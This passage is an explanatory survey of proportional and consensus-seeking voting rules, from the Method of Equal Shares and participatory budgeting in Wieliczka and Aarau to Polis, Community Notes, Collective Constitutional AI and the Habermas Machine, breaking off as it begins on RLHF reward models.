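The Method of Equal Shares is quicker to compute and was designed with budgets in mind. It gives each voter an equal amount of notional money, which can pay only for projects that the voter approves. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a guide for organisers and voters, sets out the procedure:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Discard any project whose supporters cannot afford it with the money they have left.
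3. Fund the remaining project with the most effective votes, and split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters. A supporter who has run out of money no longer counts as a vote.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no projects remain.

In the city, each of the 100 voters starts with 1,000. Northern projects have 60 effective votes each, so the method funds one of them first and charges each supporter 166.67. After six northern projects, their 60 supporters have spent everything. Southern projects now have the most effective votes, 40 each. Each project costs every supporter 250, so the method funds four of them, which uses up the rest of the money.

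Supporters who have some money left, but not enough for an equal share, each count as a fraction of a vote. In one of the guide's examples, a park costs €250 and has five supporters, three of whom have only €43 left each. Those three pay all of it, and the other two pay €60.50 each. Since 43 is 0.71 of 60.5, each of the three counts as 0.71 of a vote, which gives the park 4.13 effective votes instead of 5.

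The method can leave money unspent. If every project cost 12,500, the northern voters could afford four and the southern voters three, and 12,500 would remain. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes a common remedy, which is to rerun the method with slightly more notional money per voter each time, until the winning projects use up the real budget or would exceed it. If they would exceed it, the previous result stands. In this example, the northern voters can afford a fifth project once each voter has 1,042, and the city then spends its full budget of 100,000.

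According to *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025), the method provides extended justified representation when voters care only about how many of their approved projects win. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) explains that if voters also report how much they value each project, a group may fall short of what it is due by at most one project.

The payments also let Equal Shares meet a proportionality requirement that no rule based only on voters' utilities can meet. Such rules include the utilitarian rule, maximin and Thiele's rule. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019), which used the name Rule X for the method, shows this with two elections that both offer a choice between giving every voter a utility of 6 and giving half of them 7 and the other half 5. The requirement, a strong form of proportionality that applies when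 groups of voters are neatly nested, demands the equal outcome in one election and the unequal outcome in the other. A rule based only on utilities must make the same choice in both, so it gets one of them wrong. Equal Shares gets both right because it keeps track of which voters paid for what.

### The cost in total approval

In the city, a proportional result reduces the total number of approvals from 600 to 520, but the loss can be much larger. Baychkov, Brill and Peters (2025) report in *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* that when k projects of equal cost win, no proportional rule can guarantee more than about 2/√k of the highest possible total.

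An extreme example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 100 voters choose 100 projects to fund. Ten voters all approve the same 100 projects, and each of the other 90 approves one project that nobody else wants. Funding everything the ten want produces 1,000 approvals. But n/k is 1 here, so justified representation requires funding a project for each of the other 90 voters. That leaves ten projects for the first group, and the total falls to 190 approvals. The outcome with the higher total, however, funds nothing that the other 90 voters approve.

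The loss seems to be much smaller in practice. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) recounted the ballots from 35 Amsterdam votes and found that Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness he studied, with a small loss in total satisfaction.

Whether there is a loss depends on how we measure satisfaction. Funding projects in order of votes, whatever they cost, tends to increase the money that goes to projects people approve. It doesn't maximise the number of approved projects that win, because one expensive project can use up money that would have paid for several cheap ones. Equal Shares can therefore increase that number, as it did in the first city that used it.

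### Why proportional rules invite misreporting

Proportional rules are also not strategy-proof. Counting approvals is strategy-proof if voters care only about how many of the candidates they like are elected, because they can't gain by withholding approval from a candidate they like or giving it to one they don't. A proportional rule gives less weight to voters who already have a winner they approved, so a voter can gain by withholding approval from a popular candidate who will win anyway.

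For example, suppose five voters use Thiele's rule to fill three seats. Three voters approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. If everyone votes honestly, a, b and c win. If one of the last two voters claims to approve only d, the winners become a, b and d, all of whom that voter actually approves. Under Equal Shares, a voter can similarly leave a popular project off the ballot and save their share of its cost for something else.

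Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proved that every proportional rule has this problem, at least for certain numbers of voters. He first published the theorem in 2018. It makes three weak demands of a rule:

- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. If at least n/k voters approve only c, then c must win.
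- **Strategy-proofness.** Voters must not be able to remove names from an honest ballot and thereby keep all their approved winners and gain another.
- **Efficiency.** A candidate nobody approves must not win if there are enough others to fill the seats. Peters added this condition in 2020, after readers found a gap in the original proof.

No rule meets all three if there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of seats.

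The core of the proof is a case with three voters, three seats and four candidates. Since n/k is 1, a voter who approves only one candidate must get that candidate if nobody else approves them. Peters first shows that this holds even when the other ballots overlap.

Suppose the ballots are ab, c and d. Then c and d must win, along with either a or b. The names are arbitrary, so let a be the third winner. If voter 2 adds a, the ballots become ab, ac and d. The winners must still be a, c and d, or voter 2 could gain by removing a. Next, let voter 1 remove a, so that the ballots are b, ac and d. Now b and d must win. If a took the third seat, voter 1 would have gained by removing a, because both a and b would have won instead of just a. The third seat must therefore go to c.

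Repeating this pair of steps with different voters and candidates gives the following sequence.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | c | d | a, c, d |
| b | ac | d | b, c, d |
| b | a | cd | a, b, d |
| b | ad | c | a, b, c |
| b | d | ac | b, c, d |
| b | cd | a | a, b, d |
| b | c | ad | a, b, c |

Finally, suppose voter 1 adds a to their ballot in the last set, so that the ballots are ab, c and ad. The winners must still be a, b and c, because otherwise voter 1 could gain by removing a. Voter 3 therefore gets a but not d. But if voter 3 removes a, the ballots are the same as in the first row, where a, c and d win and voter 3 gets both a and d. Voter 3 can gain by misreporting, so the rule is not strategy-proof after all.

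Peters found this argument with a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then extended it by hand to larger elections. When the number of voters n is not a multiple of the number of seats k, the program found rules that meet the conditions in some small cases. But if any group of more than n/(k + 1) voters who approve only the same one candidate is entitled to that candidate, the conditions conflict whenever there are at least k² voters.

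### Cities that have used the method

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares, in April 2023. About 6,600 residents voted on 64 environmental projects with a budget of 1 million złoty. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) compared the result with what the usual count would have produced from the same ballots. Equal Shares left 18 per cent of voters without any project they had voted for, against 28 per cent under the usual count. The average voter got 1.61 of the projects they had voted for, instead of 1.47. Equal Shares also funded projects in the southern part of the municipality, which would otherwise have had none. The team included the method's inventors, but the figures follow directly from the ballots.

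Some of the method's results must also have been hard to explain to residents. One project costing 50,000 złoty lost because its supporters had only 49,998 left. About half of them had also voted for a larger green-space project, which took 38,700 złoty of their notional money. A few supporters might have got the smaller project funded by leaving the larger one off their ballots, which is the kind of misreporting that Peters's theorem concerns.

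Two months later, the Swiss town of Aarau used the method to divide 50,000 francs among 33 proposals. Each voter distributed ten points over at least three projects. The town chose this format partly because of a laboratory experiment described in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). Equal Shares funded 17 projects, whereas the usual count would have funded seven. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a summary of the vote, every district received something, while the usual count would have selected only city-wide projects and projects from the central district.

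The best-known losing project in Aarau was a "wild bees' paradise". It was the third most popular project, supported by a third of voters, but would have taken 40 per cent of the budget. In the Polish town of Świecie, the method funded 17 of 22 projects instead of nine, but not the second most popular one, which had the support of about 24 per cent of voters and would have taken 37 per cent of the budget. In both towns, the losing project's share of the budget would have been larger than its supporters' share of the vote.

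Equal Shares funds more projects partly because it favors cheap ones, though researchers often present the higher number as a success. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) notes that Equal Shares tends to select more projects that are individually less popular, so that more voters get something but some of them are less satisfied. A town that needs one large project, such as a bridge, might reasonably prefer another method.

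The comparisons also assume that people would have proposed the same projects and voted the same way under the usual count. In Aarau, organisers told residents in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. The average proposal cost 14 per cent of the budget, about half the average in 345 earlier budget votes elsewhere. The rule may have encouraged cheaper proposals, but differences between the cities and their budgets could also explain the gap.

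*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland had also adopted the method by December 2025.

### How voters judged it

Pournaras and colleagues surveyed Aarau's residents before and after the vote. The share who preferred Equal Shares to the usual count rose from 54 to 80 per cent, and the share who considered it fairer rose from 45 to 89 per cent. Even supporters of the bee project, who lost because of the method, tended to prefer Equal Shares and find it fairer. Explaining how the method worked added only about five percentage points to these shifts, and seeing the two possible sets of winners seems to have mattered much more.

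However, only 53 per cent of respondents understood how the method calculates the winners, and only 41 per cent thought it fair that popular projects have a harder time getting funded. People may therefore have approved of the longer, more varied list of winners without accepting the principle that produced it. Only 808 people answered the second survey, compared with 3,593 for the first, and the researchers had helped the city design the process. The results are good evidence that voters will accept the method after seeing it work, but weaker evidence that they would choose it if they fully understood its trade-offs.

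### Slates of statements written by a language model

Proportionality can also apply to opinions. Suppose an organiser wants five statements that together represent the views of 100 people. A ballot can't list every possible statement, so *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) uses a language model to write them. Participants first give their views in a survey. The process then sends the model two kinds of query. In response to a discriminative query, the model predicts how strongly a particular person would agree with a particular statement. In response to a generative query, it writes a new statement meant to be supported as strongly as possible by a certain number of people.

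With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The first step is to find a statement that its 20 biggest supporters would all support strongly, as measured by the least enthusiastic of them. The process assigns the statement to those 20 people, sets them aside and repeats with the other 80. If 60 participants held one view and 40 held another, three statements would go to the first group and two to the second. Methods that rank statements by cross-group support favour those that unite the two groups, but this process doesn't require statements to do so.

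If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation, meaning that no 20 people can all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while each rates their own assigned statement below it. Suppose there were such a group, and consider the first round in which one of its members was assigned a statement. All 20 were still available, so the model could have found a statement that 20 people rated at that level or higher. The statement it chose must have done at least as well, so the member who received it also rated it at that level or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

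*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a sequel by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, proves a weaker guarantee that allows for the model's mistakes and for statements that use up different amounts of a fixed budget. If the model's predictions of people's ratings are off by at most β, and its statements fall short of the best available by at most δ, a group can be worse off than it should be by at most 2β + δ. If the model also makes errors with the group's size or the limit on how much of the budget a statement can use, this protection covers only groups larger than the usual threshold.

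In the 2023 case study, the model consistently wrote statements with high levels of agreement, but the guarantee applies to the ratings that the model predicts, and participants do not rate most of the possible statements themselves. If the model misunderstands a minority's views, it could produce a slate that is fair according to its predictions but leaves that minority unrepresented. Such a process therefore needs to ask participants whether the final statements represent them. Training a model on a proportional objective raises a similar problem because it also relies on predictions of what people want.

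### Giving minorities a share of the veto

Sometimes a group needs to decide which options to allow rather than choose one. Legislators do this when they prohibit something, and AI developers do it when they decide which answers a model may give. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) calls this collective consent. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable, and the rule can then allow any number of options, including none.

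The paper gives three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. To prevent disproportionate burdens, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin and give each group veto power in proportion to its size. A group of s people out of n can block an option if none of them accepts it and all of them prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it. For example, to block an option, 40 people out of 100 must all prefer more than 60 per cent of the options to it.

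A proportional veto on its own can let through options that almost nobody accepts, because the people who object may disagree about which options are better. The recommended alternative is the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which replaces s/n with s divided by the number of people who accept the option. This lets a majority that objects always block the option, while small groups gain little extra power. If the other 90 people all accept an option, a group of ten that objects has a veto of 10/90, or about 11 per cent, instead of 10 per cent.

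In the hundred-person example, suppose people accept any option they value at 2 or more. Then 60 people accept A, 91 accept B and all 100 accept C. The 40 who reject A prefer both other options, which make up two-thirds of the options. Since 40/60 is greater than the remaining third, they can block A, even though it is the Condorcet winner. The nine who reject B also prefer both other options, but they can't block it because 9/91 is less than a third. The third reason for exclusion then removes B, because everyone accepts C. But if people accept only options they value at 5 or more, just nine accept C, and B is the only option left. The result can therefore depend heavily on how demanding people are.

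Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. In one, annotators had ranked four AI-generated responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark responses as unacceptable. A rule allowing every response that at least half the annotators accepted violated the proportional veto in 50 of the 319 cases. In 52 cases, the proportional veto alone allowed a response that fewer than half accepted. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core had neither problem in any of the five datasets. A theorem guarantees this, so the simpler rules' failure rates are more informative.

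The recommended rule needs an additional step to remove options when others are clearly better. Annotators unanimously accepted at least one response to 175 of the prompts, but for most of those prompts the rule also allowed responses that somebody had rejected. The additional step removes these, sometimes leaving very few options. In 60 simulated decisions about whom to prioritise for a kidney transplant, the rule with this step usually allowed only one or a few of 100 possible recipients. The simulations inferred what people would accept from a survey of their priorities, so they are weaker evidence than the annotators' own judgments. The analysis also assumes that people answer honestly, but anyone who wants to block an option they merely dislike has a reason to call it unacceptable.

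## Rewarding agreement across divided groups

Proportional rules divide an outcome between groups, which isn't possible when everyone has to share a single statement or rule. In such cases, several newer mechanisms look for options approved by people who usually disagree with one another. Researchers use the term "bridging" for ranking options by this kind of support. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), bridging systems differ in whether the organisers specify the groups or an algorithm finds them, and in how they measure support across groups.

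### Polis

Polis is open-source software for consulting large numbers of people online. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Its best-known use was in Taiwan, where the government consulted the public on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it analyses the votes:

1. It records each vote as +1, −1 or 0 and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
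2. It reduces the votes to two dimensions, which gives a map on which people who vote alike are close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
4. For each statement, it estimates each group's rate of agreement as (a + 1)/(n + 2), where n members of the group voted on the statement and a of them agreed. It then multiplies the groups' rates together.

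The product is the statement's group-aware consensus score. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and stop a few votes from producing a rate of 0 or 100 per cent.

In the hundred-person example, suppose people approve any option they value at 4 or more, and Polis identifies the three groups correctly.

| Option | Group of 51 | Group of 40 | Group of 9 | Approvals | Score |
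|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all approve | none approve | none approve | 51 | 0.002 |
| B | all approve | all approve | none approve | 91 | 0.09 |
| C | all approve | all approve | all approve | 100 | 0.87 |

C wins easily because it is the only option with support in all three groups. It is also the maximin choice. But 51 people rank it last, and it would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the others, so Polis violates the Condorcet criterion here. An "agree" vote counts the same whether someone values an option at 4 or 9, so C's score shows that everyone can accept it but doesn't measure how much they want it. If people approved only options they value at 5 or more, B would win.

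Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, takes the lowest rate of agreement among the groups instead of multiplying the rates. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) compares this to maximin, with groups in place of individuals.

The two formulas can disagree even when there are only two groups. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give the example of groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 people support. Remesh's score is highest if 42 of the supporters come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, which is 60 per cent of each. Polis multiplies the two groups' rates of support, so it would give that statement 0.36. It would give 0.43 to a statement supported by 30 people from each group, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. Replacing a supporter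 from the larger group with one from the smaller group raises the smaller group's rate by more than it lowers the larger group's, so multiplying the rates gives members of small groups extra influence.

### Community Notes

The social media platform X applies the same idea to misleading posts. Users write short notes that add context, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

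Community Notes doesn't sort people into clusters. It uses matrix factorisation, a method that finds a few numbers for each rater and each note that together reproduce the actual ratings as closely as possible. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which often corresponds to left and right. Their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note is judged by iₙ, the support that remains after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint.

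According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note must have an iₙ of at least 0.40 to be published and meet other conditions, such as having an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) adds that a note with an iₙ of −0.08 or less counts as not helpful. Notes with an iₙ between these two thresholds need more ratings.

For example, suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for every rater. The first note has an iₙ of 0.1, and its viewpoint term adds 0.4 for raters on one side and subtracts 0.4 for those on the other, so the two sides rate it 0.9 and 0.1 on average. The second note has an iₙ of 0.4 and a viewpoint term of zero, so both sides rate it 0.8. If 90 per cent of the raters are on the side that favours the first note, that note has the higher average, 0.82 against 0.80, but only the second note reaches the threshold.

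As a deliberate precaution, the model penalises large values of μ, iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large values of fᵤ and fₙ during fitting, so it tends to attribute support to viewpoint where it can. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty is equivalent to giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that show no support. If k people rate a note and the average support left after accounting for generosity and viewpoint is r, then iₙ is roughly r × k/(k + 9). A note with nine ratings therefore needs an r of 0.80 to reach the threshold, while a note with 90 ratings needs only 0.44.

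This protects against publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but many good notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had an r of at least 0.40, so they would have passed with enough further ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in this third, 44 per cent received no ratings that counted after their first day. A favourable rating can even push a note back below the threshold if the rating shows less than 0.40 of support beyond what generosity and viewpoint explain.

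The published notes seem good. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and studies in which notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. The main problems are speed and coverage. X publishes only about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. By the time a note appears, a post has historically received about 80 per cent of its engagement. Of the posts with at least one proposed note, 91 per cent never show one. The overall effect on misinformation has therefore been much smaller than the effect on posts that get a note.

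As a remedy, Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. The measures include support and opposition from each side. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 75 per cent of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 others. Raters sampled from the general population judged these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. But the proposed rule was only 0.9 hours faster for the typical note that both rules published, so most of its benefit would come from publishing more notes.

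Meta began using X's open-source algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in January 2025, and YouTube and TikTok have tested similar features. According to Laprevotte, Meta published only 6 per cent of proposed notes and concluded that its system was too slow and too easy to manipulate for use in more countries.

### Asking the public how AI models should behave

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write principles for a language model. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI and were representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, irrelevant statements and other unsuitable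 ones. Polis divided the participants, who cast 38,252 votes, into two opinion groups.

The researchers scored each statement using Polis's rule, which multiplies the levels of agreement in each group. They started with the highest-scoring statements and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The cut-off score was 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

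This process was stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as "a kind of rule by the majority". Since no group's rate can exceed 1, a product of 0.723 requires at least 72 per cent agreement in each group. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller group would have failed. Still, the shares of people agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points on the median statement, so a simple count would probably have selected many of the same principles.

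Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
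| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The Elo ratings come from people who compared the models' answers. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, and the difference in harmlessness was barely significant. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The reduction was especially large for disability, which the public's constitution specifically mentioned. These tests show that public input needn't make a model less capable. They do not measure how closely the model followed the principles, and the process left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

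OpenAI took a different approach, comparing public opinion with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched theirs about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

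OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt, weighing public preferences against safety policy, product plans and practical constraints.

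OpenAI therefore describes no voting rule for the final decision. The automated method did use a form of aggregation, but it rewarded overall agreement with participants and gave no special weight to cross-group support. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. Participants gave the company useful advice but had no power over the result.

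### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank statements that people have submitted, whereas Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the machine, mostly on groups of about five people discussing British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

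Each participant writes a short opinion in private. A language model uses these opinions to draft possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show. Participants then rank these statements themselves and criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write revised statements, which the participants rank in the same way.

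Both the predicted and the real elections use the Schulze method, which chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. If there is a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is its smallest majority. Suppose two of the 51 people in the hundred-person example switch to the ranking C, A, B. A now beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 89 to 11, and C beats A by 51 to 49. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 60, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 51, so A ranks above C. A's direct victory over B also has a strength of 60, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 51, so A ranks above B and wins. The method also prevents several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

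So a new mechanism can still incorporate an old criterion. Both Polis and the Habermas Machine look for common ground, but in the original hundred-person example Polis chooses C, while the Habermas Machine's Schulze method chooses A, which 40 people value at only 1. Under the Schulze method, a statement that 51 of the 100 people rank first wins, even if the model has drafted a better compromise. Any protection for the minority has to come from the drafting, the criticisms and the majority's willingness to support a compromise.

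An earlier version of the system used other rules, ranging from the utilitarian rule to one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* favors rankings because adding up welfare requires questionable comparisons between people, and because people might exaggerate how strongly they feel. The essay also reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to participants' support for the statements.

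The experiments had 5,734 participants. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. Mediators earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an expert.

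Participants preferred the revised statements to the original ones in about two-thirds of cases. Their opinions also moved closer together, and the majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 23 to 39 per cent. The views of 372 other people who only read one another's opinions did not converge in this way. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when their statements won, so the convergence may be due to mediation rather than AI.

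Tessler and colleagues estimated how much minority opinions contributed to the machine's group statements by placing each opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the revised statements gave them more than proportional weight. But people's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

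A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced similar results. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that opinions shifted in a consistent direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for instance, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that these rankings cannot show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or were merely shown wording they all find acceptable. The shift in opinions suggests that more than clever wording was involved, although persuasive wording could also change people's opinions. The philosophical objection is harder to test. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation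 should be organised to produce consensus. If discussion is meant to help people understand and challenge one another, a statement that everyone endorses is not enough, because the participants never speak to each other.

### Does broad support reward bland statements?

A statement might win support from every group because it is vague enough for each to interpret in its own way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this on four Polis datasets and found no significant relationship between a statement's ambiguity and its support across groups. The correlations were close to zero or negative, which suggests that concrete proposals can win as much support across groups as vague ones.

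But a statement can be clear and still too obvious to be useful. One principle in the public's constitution is that the model should choose the friendliest response. Few people would oppose this, but it resolves no serious disagreement. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that consensus is more meaningful on issues that matter to people, and Polis's product doesn't take this into account. Organisers can partly compensate by reading the rest of Polis's report, which also lists the statements that divide the groups.

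A preference for uncontroversial principles can make a model less representative of people's political views. The model trained on the public's constitution gave answers to political survey questions that were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's answers. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. That is a fault only if people want a chatbot to reflect their political views rather than keep out of politics.

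In the Habermas Machine experiments, outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that maximising support in much larger groups could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It suggests finding common ground within groups of ten first, then between those groups, and so on, though nobody had tested this when the essay appeared.

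### Vetoes and the choice of groups

Multiplying rates of agreement gives small groups a great deal of power, because even one small group united against a statement can prevent it from scoring highly. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents this as intentional. In the hundred-person example, nine people reduce B's score to 0.09 although the other 91 all approve it. This may be justified if B would violate the nine people's rights, but it is much harder to justify if they oppose B out of hostility to the other 91. The score is the same in both cases because the votes are the same.

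This power also depends on the algorithm treating the nine as a separate group. If it grouped them with the 51, B would have 85 per cent support in a group of 60 and full support in the group of 40. Its score would rise from 0.09 to 0.82 with no change in the votes. C would still win with 0.96, but B would no longer look divisive. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, accepts in its guide *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to find opinion groups.

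A fixed cut-off is also stricter in consultations with more groups. A statement that is equally popular in every group needs 85 per cent agreement in each of two groups to reach Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723, but would need 94 per cent in each of five. Polis found five groups when 104 people in Taiwan voted on AI regulation in 2024, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

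Specifying the groups in advance avoids this instability, and in a project for Israelis and Palestinians the relevant division is obvious. In other projects, somebody has to decide which divisions matter. Community Notes has a related limitation because it uses only one scale of viewpoints. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) quotes X's explanation that this is "to avoid overfitting", meaning that a more complicated model might fit chance patterns in the data. But on an issue that divides people in some other way, a one-scale model could count support from one side as agreement between opponents.

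Blair and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing one set of groups. Each statement divides participants into those who approve it and those who don't. Their method measures how well a statement bridges each of these divisions and takes the average. In one version, the score for each division is 4 × p × q, where p is the share of all participants who support the statement and are on one side of the division, and q is the share who support it and are on the other. In the hundred-person example, again with approval at 4 or more, the supporters of B include 51 people who approve A and 40 who don't, which gives 4 × 0.51 × 0.40, or 0.82. They all agree about B and about C, so those divisions score 0, and B's average is 0.27. C scores 0.44 and A scores 0. C still wins, but nine people can no longer reduce B's score almost to zero. In tests on real votes, this method was also much less sensitive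 to missing votes than Polis's.

Another answer is the proportional veto. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) develops practical algorithms for applying it to very large sets of possible statements and suggests using such a rule inside the Habermas Machine. Nine people out of 100 could then block a statement only if they all preferred more than 91 per cent of the alternatives to it. This would limit what a small hostile group could block while protecting a large minority from a majority that always votes together.

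Hostile groups can exploit Community Notes in a different way, by coordinating their ratings. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

### Facts that divide people

The most serious objection to Community Notes is that a true statement may divide people as sharply as a false one. If nearly everyone on one side rejects an accurate note, the model attributes most of the note's support to viewpoint, and the note stays hidden. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of crowd participation across languages, points out that bridging algorithms do not address bias by omission. Evidence that published notes are accurate doesn't answer this objection because it excludes the accurate notes that X never published. Readers also can't tell whether a post has no note because it is true, because nobody checked it, or because raters disagreed.

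For a fact-checking system, this is a major drawback, since corrections may matter most on divisive subjects. A reasonable defence is that a note one side dismisses as propaganda might not persuade the people who most need it, and publishing many such notes could reduce trust in the rest. Cross-group support may therefore be a good test of which notes will persuade people, but it is an incomplete test of truth, so a platform that relies on it needs another way to handle important facts that one side rejects.

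The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group shares a false belief, the statement they agree on may repeat it. Citizens' assemblies ordinarily hear from experts before they deliberate, but the virtual assembly that tested the machine did not. Tessler and colleagues recommend using the machine as part of a larger process.

Collective Constitutional AI suggests a partial solution. Its participants voted on general principles, including several about objectivity, rather than on particular disputed facts. When Huang and colleagues asked the resulting model whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. People who would disagree about a particular correction may still agree that a model should follow the evidence, although this leaves the model to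 decide what the evidence shows.

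## The voting rule hidden in training on human feedback

The designers of Polis and the Habermas Machine chose their voting rules deliberately. The usual way of training a language model on people's judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also contains a voting rule, but one that came in with a statistical formula. RLHF has three steps:

1. Labelers compare answers. Each sees a prompt with two possible answers and picks the better one.
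2. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a function that gives every answer a single score predicting how people will judge it.
3. The developer trains the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

When labelers disagree, the second step has to combine their judgments into one score per answer, so it is an aggregation rule even if the developer doesn't think of it as one.

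### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

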